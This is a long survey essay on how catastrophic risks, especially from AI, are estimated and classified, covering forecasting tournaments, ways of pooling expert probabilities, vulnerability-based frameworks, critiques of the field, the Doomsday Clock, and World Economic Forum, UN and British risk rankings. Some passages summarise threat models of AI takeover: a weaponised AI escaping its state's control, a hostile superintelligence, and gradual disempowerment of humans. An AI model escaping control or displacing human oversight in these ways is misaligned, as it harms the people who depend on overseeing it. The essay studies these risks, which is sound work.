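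Who is asked can affect an estimate more than the evidence does. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken. The question was slightly reworded from the 2023 survey, and AI had advanced a good deal between the survey and the event, but the figure was probably high mainly because worried people are more likely to attend.

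### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
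| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more, but this does not clearly make the specialists' 3 per cent for extinction more trustworthy than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. The specialists seem to have expected fast progress everywhere, which was nearly right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing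 would change and one that extended the current trend.

The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. After the tournament, participants gave new estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so the assumption alone did not bring the two groups into agreement. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

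### What such numbers can bear

Reaching 2100 without an AI disaster would do little to settle the argument. The specialists put the chance of that outcome at 97 per cent and the superforecasters at 99.6 per cent, so by Bayes's theorem it should shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.03.

The format of the question can change estimates by far more than that. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. Specialists' answers would probably change less, but nobody knows by how much, and no catalogue of hazards has tested its experts in this way.

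Someone then has to combine the answers. The medians from the follow-up study, 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, can be treated as the views of two people, with odds of 0.25 and 0.0012.

- Averaging the two probabilities gives (20 + 0.12) / 2, or about 10 per cent.
- The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.25 × 0.0012, or 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7 per cent.
- Multiplying the odds gives 0.0003, a probability of 0.03 per cent.

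The same two opinions therefore support 1 in 10, which happens to be Ord's figure, or 1 in 60, or 1 in 3,300. Averaging the probabilities is right for a donor who thinks that one group or the other is right but cannot tell which. For that donor there is an even chance that the risk is 20 per cent, and the low figure hardly affects the average. The geometric mean suits people who have looked at the same evidence and made separate errors in weighing it. Its defenders say that it handles extreme forecasts better, but Ord was among those who objected to using it by default. A reader made the same complaint about *Dissolving AI Risk*, an estimate built on the geometric mean. The reader accepted the method for forecasters of similar standing but thought *Dissolving AI Risk* was far too confident that it applied. Multiplying the odds starts from even odds and treats each opinion as independent evidence,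 which is plainly wrong here because both groups had read the same material.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports at least a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, because one face is known to have one, but a chance as high as 4 in 6 is plausible, because only two faces are known to be blank. Someone pressed for a single probability might say 1 in 3, based on the faces they have seen, which would hide how much they don't know.

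A worried expert's estimate of 25 per cent is ambiguous in the same way. The expert could have good evidence, most of it pointing to safety, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn proposes that governments also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This is easy to try, but Lohn concedes that the answers would be guesses too, that forecasters have had far less practice at giving them, and that the rules for combining them can produce strange results.

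## Classifying by weaknesses in society, 2018 onwards

Ord and the tournament's organisers both began with a list of causes and estimated how likely each was to end humanity. In 2018 researchers in Cambridge and Copenhagen proposed starting instead with the things people depend on and the ways these can fail. Their papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures*, which grew out of a 2016 conference held by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

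### What breaks, how it spreads and why nobody stopped it

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, split a catastrophe into three parts. The first is a critical system, one whose disturbance beyond some limit would seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arranged these systems in seven levels, from physical conditions such as temperature, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and human systems such as food supply and health care.

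The second part is a way for the damage to spread, since a crop failure confined to one region is not a global catastrophe. Wind can carry dust around the world, transport and communication networks can carry people and software, and some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, copy themselves. The third part is a failure to prevent or limit the harm, whether by individuals, between people, within institutions or internationally.

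One of their examples is a pandemic that begins when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory.

1. The disease attacks the body, so the first critical systems to fail are anatomical. Health care and food supply could follow if enough people were ill or stayed at home.
2. The pathogen copies itself, and airports and other transport hubs take it around the world.
3. A researcher may have lacked skill or misjudged the danger, the laboratory may have been short of staff, and governments may have failed to monitor it or enforce the rules.

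A pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases looks much the same in the first two steps but differs in the third. A list organized by cause might put both under a single entry, although they need different remedies.

Avin and colleagues include "weaponised artificial intelligence" among their eight sample scenarios. Their description of a cyber-attack shows how a state might release an AI built to attack an enemy's computers and then lose control of it.

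1. The attack shuts down health and security systems and disrupts mines and power plants, all of which belong to the top level, human arrangements.
2. It travels through digital networks, faster still if the software copies itself.
3. Operators may have trusted the system too much, a ministry may have skipped tests to stay ahead of a rival, and no treaty may have covered such weapons.

Sorting disasters this way helps identify remedies that work against several of them. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so ways of producing food without it would help after any of them. Computer systems that can survive an AI attack can also survive criminals and programming errors. Avin and colleagues add that such a measure is not necessarily the best choice, because probability, cost and effectiveness still matter.

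The scheme works less well for a hostile superintelligence, which, unlike dust from an asteroid, could attack whichever system its opponents had neglected. Armstrong thought general precautions would be of little use against one for this reason. Avin and colleagues also gave no probabilities, and they chose their eight scenarios, which include an asteroid impact and nuclear war, partly because those scenarios were familiar. Their classification reorganised a list of causes but still depended on one.

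### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues, who study disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, expressed existential risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If any of the three factors is zero, the risk is zero. An earthquake does not endanger a city outside the earthquake zone, or one whose buildings and institutions can withstand it.

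Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance this century of an event that blocks sunlight worldwide, and a 10 per cent chance that the resulting famine ends in permanent collapse. The risk of permanent collapse from such an event is then 0.2 per cent this century. Emergency food stores that halved the chance of the famine ending in collapse would cut that risk to 0.1 per cent, as would preventing half of the asteroid impacts, eruptions and nuclear wars that would block sunlight.

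Liu and colleagues accept that this reasoning fails for a few hazards that no society could survive, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether superintelligence is one of these hazards. The medians in the 2008 Oxford survey suggest that its respondents thought it was. People who expect AI to cause damage more slowly have much more reason to work on reducing society's vulnerability.

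They also sorted vulnerabilities by how far people are responsible for them, borrowing from the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Kind of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, here and now | Constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | No asteroid defence; no warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Active | Careless action | Security flaws in widely used computer chips; worldwide reliance on a few staple crops |
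| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false; software flaws that spy agencies keep secret |

AI fits awkwardly into this classification. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although hardly anyone intends to build one, and elsewhere they call AI a hazard. Their discussion of AI surveillance is more useful because it shows how a single technology could lower one risk on a conventional list and raise two others. Better surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a nuclear power hides its missiles, making deterrence less stable.

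Liu and colleagues find some support for looking at vulnerability in how past civilisations fell. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, the introduction to the special issue, add that ecological communities seem to have lost resilience before asteroids or volcanoes could cause mass extinctions. But nobody has measured vulnerability on a scale that would allow the multiplication, so the formula is mostly a reminder of what to look for. The list of vulnerabilities is also about as open-ended as Özbekhan's 49 Continuous Critical Problems.

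### "Democratising Risk"

The Cambridge and Copenhagen papers were polite about earlier work. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, were much less so, although Cremer worked at Bostrom's own institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They called the dominant way of studying the subject the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs:

- transhumanism
- total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, counting everyone who will ever live
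- strong longtermism, which they describe as sometimes obliging people to choose whatever is best for the far future

Cremer and Kemp thought few people shared all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broader family to which utilitarians belong. In another, of 760 members of the main transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp objected that a small group had built its own values into the definition of a danger to everyone, for instance by counting technological stagnation as a catastrophe. They did not claim that an unpopular view must be wrong.

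Ord had tried to avoid this by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until people were safe and could reflect on it together. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential, or when we are safe from them, without first deciding what that potential is. They conceded that extinction is an easier case, because most people would agree that it should be avoided, whatever else they value. They therefore wanted researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

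Cremer and Kemp's second charge was that lists of extinction risks favour speculative dangers. To put a hazard on such a list, someone has to tell a story in which it kills everyone. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which limits the stories they can tell. There is far less data on future AI, so stories about it are harder to rule out. Cremer and Kemp argued that a field searching for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would instead ask how much a given process raises the chance of extinction in the world as it is, including through its effects on other dangers.

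Their argument shows that how easily people can tell stories about a risk can distort a ranking, but not that the ranking was wrong about AI. Rapid progress in AI has also made the stories less speculative than they were in 2021. Missing data can also lead people to say too little about a danger.

Cremer and Kemp also noticed an inconsistency in the remedies. Researchers on existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous experiments with pathogens, but preferred to make AI safe rather than stop or delay it. Cremer and Kemp suspected this was because advanced AI is central to the future that techno-utopians want. Another possible reason is the one Yudkowsky had given in reply to Joy, that a ban on AI would not hold.

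Finally, they warned that fear of extinction could justify extreme measures. Their main example was Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, in which some future invention makes mass destruction so easy that only worldwide surveillance and preventive policing could stop it. Bostrom, too, was describing a weakness in society, the inability of governments to watch or restrain everyone. Classifying by vulnerability therefore still requires a political judgement about which features of a society are weaknesses, and some people would regard this limit on government power as freedom.

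### Funders and other critics reply

By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, though not all the AI money concerned existential risk. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post published with their paper, Cremer (2021) described how she thought this concentration of money affected debate. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which was in its twenty-eighth version. Some of them, often senior, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders, though Cremer did not know whether that fear was justified. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

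The funders denied being hostile to such criticism. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for more critical work. Another funder wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions, and a commenter answering for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted its displeasure did not speak for it. Because these promises were public, breaking them would have been embarrassing. But some researchers had already decided to keep quiet, and the promises could not undo that. Several people had told Cremer privately that they agreed with her but did not want to be named.

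Others criticised the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it covered too much and asserted more than it argued. For example, Cremer and Kemp wrote that nobody had explained why Bostrom's policy of developing protective technologies first would work better than bans, but they did not discuss the arguments people had made. They answered that they meant the paper as something like a research agenda, listing questions that still needed work. They also said that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to devise the Cambridge scheme, had called the paper polemical too. So the disagreement was not simply between people who studied hazards and people who studied systems.

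Cremer and Kemp had remarked that it was unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry. Another commenter replied that almost half of all children might die young in such a world. This is a good answer, since few moral views are indifferent to children's deaths. Rubi also objected that democracy gives no vote to future generations. Cremer and Kemp had argued that ordinary voters are often more cautious than their governments, for example about using nuclear weapons, but voters who are cautious for their own sake may still undervalue people who are not yet born.

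Researchers at the Cambridge centre reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper in a 2024 anthology, along with Avin's scheme and the Copenhagen paper.

### Extreme climate change

Kemp soon applied the approach to climate change, which he thought the lists had underrated. *Climate Endgame*, which he and ten co-authors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022, argues for studying the worst outcomes, including extinction. They argued that scientists had paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it was. About 30 million people lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and two billion could by 2070.

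Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, partly because it is hard to see how heat alone would kill everyone. Kemp and his co-authors focused more on how warming could cause famine, extreme weather, war and the spread of disease at the same time, leaving societies less able to recover from anything else. They therefore defined the danger zone by the fragility of societies as well as by temperature.

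Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in the same journal that researchers already relied too much on implausibly high emissions. The objection weakens the figure of two billion, which comes from a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth. It weakens the general argument less, since warming could also exceed expectations if the climate is more sensitive than scientists think. But they have narrowed the likely range for that sensitivity, so the worst cases have probably become less likely. *Climate Endgame* is a research agenda and does not estimate how likely extinction is.

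### AI as a pressure on many systems

Lists that classify risks by cause usually give AI one entry and one probability, but AI appears in many places when risks are classified by weaknesses in society. It can be a tool of surveillance, a weapon against power grids or a source of propaganda that makes it harder for governments to cooperate. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke treat AI this way in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 list, which has an entry on AI in military decisions, is also closer to this approach than to the foundation's 2015 list.

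In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, cyber-attacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions over years until they collapse under a shock that a healthy society would have survived. Accumulative catastrophes have the same structure as Liu and colleagues' boring apocalypses, but AI causes most of the vulnerability.

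*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues, came out in January 2025 and does not need a collapse at all. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in these roles, companies and governments that use it will outcompete those that don't.
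3. People then lose the influence that came from being needed.
4. They can't easily repair the damage in one system by using another. Voters, for example, can restrain companies only while the state still responds to voters.
5. Eventually people may be unable to regain control, or even to secure what they need to live.

If the loss were permanent, it would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone and every step looked like ordinary economic growth.

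Sceptics reply that if each person had an AI that faithfully served their interests, the AIs would warn them and help them resist. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that this is enough, because a person or company that held back would still lose to competitors who did not. People would therefore need to coordinate, which good AI advisers might make easier. Sceptics also reply that people would own the machines and could live on the income, as landowners once did. But ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to enforce it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly compare such governments with those that live on oil revenue and neglect their people.

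Evidence for either theory would be hard to interpret. A slow catastrophe should give earlier warning than a sudden one, for instance through a falling share of income going to workers, but the same signs would appear in a world that adapted successfully. Kasirzadeh's version is also hard to delimit, because almost any social harm might weaken institutions a little. Nor is collapse enough for an existential catastrophe, since the survivors might rebuild. Gradual disempowerment avoids that difficulty because the AI systems that displaced people would still be there, but it assumes AI that can do nearly everything people do, as do most accounts of sudden takeover.

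### Why lists by cause stayed dominant

Cremer and Kemp counted a total of 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, compared with 24 for the 2018 Copenhagen paper. Bostrom's papers had been out much longer, but they also averaged more citations per year, about 39 each compared with about eight for the Copenhagen paper.

The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann offered one explanation, recounted by Beard and Torres, for why some risks get more attention than others. She called asteroids, pandemics and AI "sexy" risks. They strike suddenly, each has an obvious set of experts, and the technological ones appeal to our belief in human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks such as soil erosion or overpopulation build up slowly and cross many disciplines, so they are a poor fit for universities and their funders. For example, a donor can hire a biosecurity specialist much more easily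 than someone who understands every threat to the food supply.

It is also easier to assign probabilities to risks when they are listed by cause. A forecaster can estimate the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity, and can in principle turn out to be right or wrong. Distrust of government is much harder to put a probability on, because it would do its harm through other disasters. Counting that harm both under distrust and under each disaster would make the total too high.

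Some of the people who proposed the alternatives did not mean to replace the lists. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that how best to sort risks depends partly on the purpose, and that studying different kinds of risk "needn’t be a zero-sum game". A minister with little time probably needs a list of dangers, while an official planning the electricity supply needs to know what could fail.

Money is only part of the explanation. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI were more than five times its grants for global catastrophic risks in general, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for Avin's work and for the 2016 conference. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI research, contributed to the conference as well.

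## The Doomsday Clock and the World Economic Forum rankings

Many people who never see the lists that philosophers and foundations compile have seen news stories about the Doomsday Clock or the World Economic Forum's yearly ranking of global risks. The Clock dates from 1947, and the Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, has published its *Global Risks Report* for about twenty years. Both were well established before they included AI, so they help to show when people outside the small circle around Bostrom's institute began to count AI as a global danger.

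### Who sets the Clock

The Doomsday Clock shows the last minutes before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it on the cover in 1947, when the publication grew from a newsletter into a magazine. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, designed it. She chose seven minutes to midnight because it "looked good", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the 'Doomsday Clock' says, we're still 3 minutes from midnight*.

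The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then decided when to move the hand, after talking to scientists and other experts. He first moved it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. When he died in 1973, a board of experts took over. It meets twice a year, according to a question-and-answer page reposted by TRANSCEND, a peace-studies network. The board took its present name, the Science and Security Board, in 2008, when the Bulletin split its board of directors in two, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*. Its members also consult a Board of Sponsors, which included 15 Nobel laureates in 2016 and eight in 2026.

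The board's members set the clock without a formula. They discuss the year's events, agree on a setting and publish a statement of their reasons. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told the Canadian magazine The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that the time does not come from feeding data into computers.

For sixty years the Doomsday Clock moved mainly for nuclear reasons. The hand reached two minutes to midnight in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and went back to 17 minutes in 1991, when they signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. In January 2007 the board added climate change, and named the world's 27,000 nuclear weapons and the damage warming would do to the places where people live as the two main sources of catastrophe.

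### How AI entered the statements

AI had entered the yearly statement by January 2016. In *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board wrote that advances in biotechnology, in AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", and in the cyber realm could create risks on a global scale. The long statement mentions AI only in that clause. The board used "existential" only for nuclear weapons and climate change, and explained that it meant a literal threat to the existence of civilisation.

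A year later the board went slightly further. Bronson wrote in *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) that only one technology could have destroyed the planet in 1947, and that future work in biology, AI and computing "may pose similar global challenges". The board thought autonomous machines could become an existential threat within decades if nobody governed them well. Its main example was a weapon that decides to kill without human supervision, which is very different from the misaligned superintelligence on Bostrom's list.

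In January 2023, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, the board moved the hand from 100 seconds to 90. ChatGPT had been released two months earlier. The clock stayed at 90 seconds in 2024, but AI now came first among the disruptive technologies. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It called the existential risk from further progress "highly contested", with some respected experts fearing it and others considering it speculative and a distraction from present harms. It also warned that AI tools combined with biological technology "may radically empower individuals to misuse biology".

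The board moved the hand by one second in January 2025, to 89 seconds to midnight. It wrote in the *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) that AI had raised the risk that somebody would design new biological weapons.

The latest setting, announced on 27 January 2026, is 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. The board mainly blamed the major powers, which it thought had become more aggressive and nationalistic. Its summary in the *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, as if AI were a fourth hazard of the same kind.

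The detailed section on technology, in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), gives a different impression. It describes three main ways in which AI could do harm:

- Someone could use it to design new pathogens.
- Armed forces could rely on it too heavily in command and control, above all for nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human.
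- It could fill public debate with falsehoods, which would make it harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Each of these makes another danger worse. The section also covers missile defence, weapons in orbit and cuts to American science, but it does not discuss an AI that pursues its own goals or escapes control. Although AI has become much more prominent in the statements since 2016, the board still treats it mostly as something that worsens nuclear, biological and information risks. This is close to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 list and far from Ord's, in which unaligned AI is the largest single danger.

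The board's history probably explains some of this. Its members are mostly experts on nuclear weapons and climate, so they have something to add on how AI affects nuclear command.

### One hand for several dangers

One objection to the Clock is that a single hand cannot represent such different dangers. A nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon, warming builds up over decades, and experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. If one danger grows while another shrinks, the hand may not move.

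In January 2016 the board left the Clock's hand where it was. Six powers had reached a nuclear agreement with Iran the previous year, and nearly 200 countries had agreed in Paris to limit warming, but the board decided that bad news had at least offset both successes. Anyone who looked only at the Clock would have thought little had happened. Similarly, in 2026 the board did not divide the four-second move among its causes, so nobody can tell how much of it was due to AI.

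The distances are also hard to interpret. The hand stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because the crisis ended before anyone reset it. That is about five times as far from midnight as the 2026 setting of 85 seconds, but few historians would call the world of 2026 five times as dangerous as it was during the crisis. Langsdorf chose the starting point by eye, so only the direction of a move is very informative. The board also has little room left to move the hand closer to midnight. Before 2017 it had never moved the hand by less than a minute, but in 2025 it described a one-second move as a sign of "extreme danger".

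Others have questioned the board's judgement. When the board moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight in 2015, *Atomic Scientists* (Borenstein, 2015), an Associated Press report, quoted experts who thought the setting far too gloomy. The Christian Science Monitor reported doubts about whether physicists and environmental scientists are qualified to assess world politics.

The Bulletin essentially answers that the Clock is a symbol, not a measurement. Bronson wrote in 2017 that each setting "galvanizes a global debate" about whether the planet is safer than it was a year earlier. The board publishes its reasons for each danger separately, so readers can find its reasoning on AI. The Bulletin groups these dangers together on the grounds that "because humans created them, we can control them". This works as an inclusion criterion, since it excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes.

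The answer is a good defence of the Clock as publicity, but it does not justify citing the setting as evidence that the risk has risen by some amount. The criterion also fits AI awkwardly, because writers from Wiener to Armstrong worried that people might create a machine they could not control.

### How the Forum ranks risks

The World Economic Forum's rankings look more like measurements because they come from a survey with more than a thousand respondents. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This is a much lower threshold than extinction, or even than the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed. In the 2023 edition, respondents ranked a cost-of-living crisis as the most severe risk for the next two years.

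The Forum sends its questionnaire to people in its own network, including academics, executives, officials and members of civil society groups. For the 2026 edition, it collected responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 and kept 1,302 after removing apparent duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. The Forum reports that 1,105 people answered the questions behind the main rankings. They scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

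The rankings cover only the risks on a list that the Forum sets beforehand and revises every year, though respondents can suggest missing ones. The Forum added the cost-of-living crisis and misinformation for the 2023 edition. For the 2025 edition, it added online harms and merged terrorism into armed conflict.

The Forum made its largest revision in the *Global Risks Report 2024*. It added seven risks, including labour shortages and climate tipping points, and removed several failures of governance, such as ineffective international institutions and failure to adapt to climate change. It explained that the list should contain the risks themselves, not an "exposure or vulnerability" to them. The Copenhagen researchers had drawn the same distinction for the opposite purpose, to bring vulnerabilities into the study of catastrophe.

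The same revision gave AI its own entry. The Forum's 2023 definitions had listed it as an example under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", along with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse.

### AI's rank from 2023 to 2026

| Edition | Dates of the survey | Entry | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September to October 2022 | Frontier technologies, including AI | 32nd of 32 | 18th of 32 |
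| 2024 | September to October 2023 | AI | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 |
| 2025 | September to October 2024 | AI | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 |
| 2026 | August to September 2025 | AI | 30th of 33 | 5th of 33 |

The jump from 18th to 6th probably overstates how much opinion changed. The *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) drew on a survey that closed weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the rise must reflect what respondents learned in the following year. But the survey had also changed to give AI its own entry. The remaining frontier technologies then came about 24th over ten years. The old combined entry, at 18th, had stood between the two, as one would expect if respondents were already more worried about AI than about other technologies in the group, such as the metaverse. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows that an earlier entry, "adverse tech advances",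 came eighth over ten years in the 2022 edition.

AI's ranks in the World Economic Forum survey have hardly changed since 2024, although AI has advanced a great deal. Respondents put it near the bottom of the list of risks for the next two years and near the top for the next ten. In the 2026 edition it ranks 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk.

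The Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see the dangers of AI as still distant, or they may see them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second is true, the entry for AI understates concern about it. Misinformation ranked first over two years in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) attributed some of its spread to AI tools. The report also warned against complacency when AI slipped from 29th to 31st.

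It is also unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind when they rank AI fifth or sixth. The 2024 edition said that the high ten-year rank probably reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risk, but the survey asked respondents only for a score. The 2026 chapter on AI covers jobs, society and global security. A respondent who expects mass unemployment may well give the same score as one who expects extinction.

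AI also entered the top ten for the coming year in the 2026 edition, in eighth place. Only 4 per cent of respondents chose it, or about 50 people. Cyber insecurity came ninth with 3 per cent, so a dozen different answers could have reversed the order.

### What a ranking of perceptions measures

The Forum asks respondents to score the "likely impact" of each risk, which is ambiguous for a disaster that would be terrible but probably won't happen. Someone who thinks a nuclear war very unlikely could score it 7 for its severity or 2 for its low probability. Respondents seem to combine the two. In the 2025 edition, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons came 19th in the ten-year ranking, nine places below pollution, though hardly anyone can believe that a nuclear war would do less harm than ordinary pollution. Each respondent weighs severity and probability privately, so the ranks cannot be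 converted into probabilities or death tolls.

The scale also stops at 7, so a bad recession can receive the same top score as human extinction. This makes the survey a poor way to compare existential risks with lesser ones, though the Forum never claimed it was for that purpose.

Averaging hides disagreement. Suppose five people give AI a 7 and five give it a 1, while ten people give inflation a 4. Both risks average 4. The forecasting tournament of 2022 found this kind of split over AI. Ranks discard even more information, because they don't show whether fifth place is well ahead of sixth or tied with it.

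Many changes in the rankings follow the news. Inflation ranked seventh on the two-year list in the 2024 edition, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of measures such as tariffs and sanctions as weapons, rose from ninth to first on that list in 2026 after a year of trade disputes, though the same respondents ranked it 19th over ten years. The respondents also change each year, and their number has varied from 909 to 1,490 over these four editions, so a difference of a place or two from one year to the next means very little.

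The ranking is better evidence about its respondents. It records the worries of a large group of well-connected people, many of whom run companies or government departments. The 30th place over two years is more useful than the fifth place over ten for judging whether executives are likely to spend money on AI safety next year.

### The United Nations survey

The United Nations carried out its own survey in 2024 with a risk institute at the National University of Singapore. The idea came from the Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. The organisers expected to publish the results before a summit that September (United Nations, 2024), but the first *UN Global Risk Report* came out in July 2025.

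Its compilers drew a list of 28 risks from more than 40 well-known risk reports, according to the United Nations' account of the method. Baum had searched earlier lists in much the same way for the Global Challenges Foundation. A list made this way is unlikely to miss anything that worries other compilers, but it also repeats their choices. Those reports probably included the Forum's, so the two lists are not independent evidence that AI belongs on them.

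More than 1,100 people answered the UN's survey. They were in 136 countries according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, or 134 according to the International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025). The UN asked about likelihood as well as severity and combined the answers into a single importance score. This removes some of the ambiguity in the World Economic Forum's question, though readers who see only the combined score still can't tell whether a risk is likely but minor or unlikely but severe. Large-scale pollution and inaction on climate change scored high on likelihood and severity.

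The UN also asked how well international institutions had prepared for each risk. Eleven risks were rated both very important and poorly prepared for, and the report calls them "global vulnerabilities". They include AI, cybersecurity breakdown and the concentration of power through technology. The report uses "vulnerabilities" in a different sense from the Copenhagen researchers, since most of the eleven are hazards, such as a new pandemic. The question about preparation resembles the donors' test of neglectedness, but it concerns how ready institutions are, not how much money is spent.

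The *UN Global Risk Report* found more concern about AI, other frontier technologies and cybersecurity in North Africa and Asia, while respondents in Europe, the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa ranked misinformation higher than those elsewhere. It is hard to say how much of the concern about technology is about AI in particular, because the UN put AI and "frontier tech" in a single entry, as the Forum had done until 2023.

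## Hazard lists in government and law

Some government hazard lists impose duties, unlike the Doomsday Clock or the *Global Risks Report*. An entry may lead a ministry to write a plan, an agency to report to a legislature, or a company to publish its safety procedures. The people who write such lists have to consider who will act on each entry, and this has affected where they put AI.

### How Britain scores its risks

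The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners. The *National Risk Register* (2023) covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks and floods to the insolvency of a fuel supplier. Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. A 2004 Act requires police forces, councils and other local responders to assess the risk of emergencies in their own areas, and the national list helps them do it.

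Officials must choose one version of a risk before they can score it, since a flood, for example, can damage a single cellar or a whole city. They use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely ones. Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required the scenario to be challenging yet plausible, and to draw on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. The rule stops departments from comparing the worst case of one danger with the best case of another.

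Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Measures of impact include deaths and economic cost.

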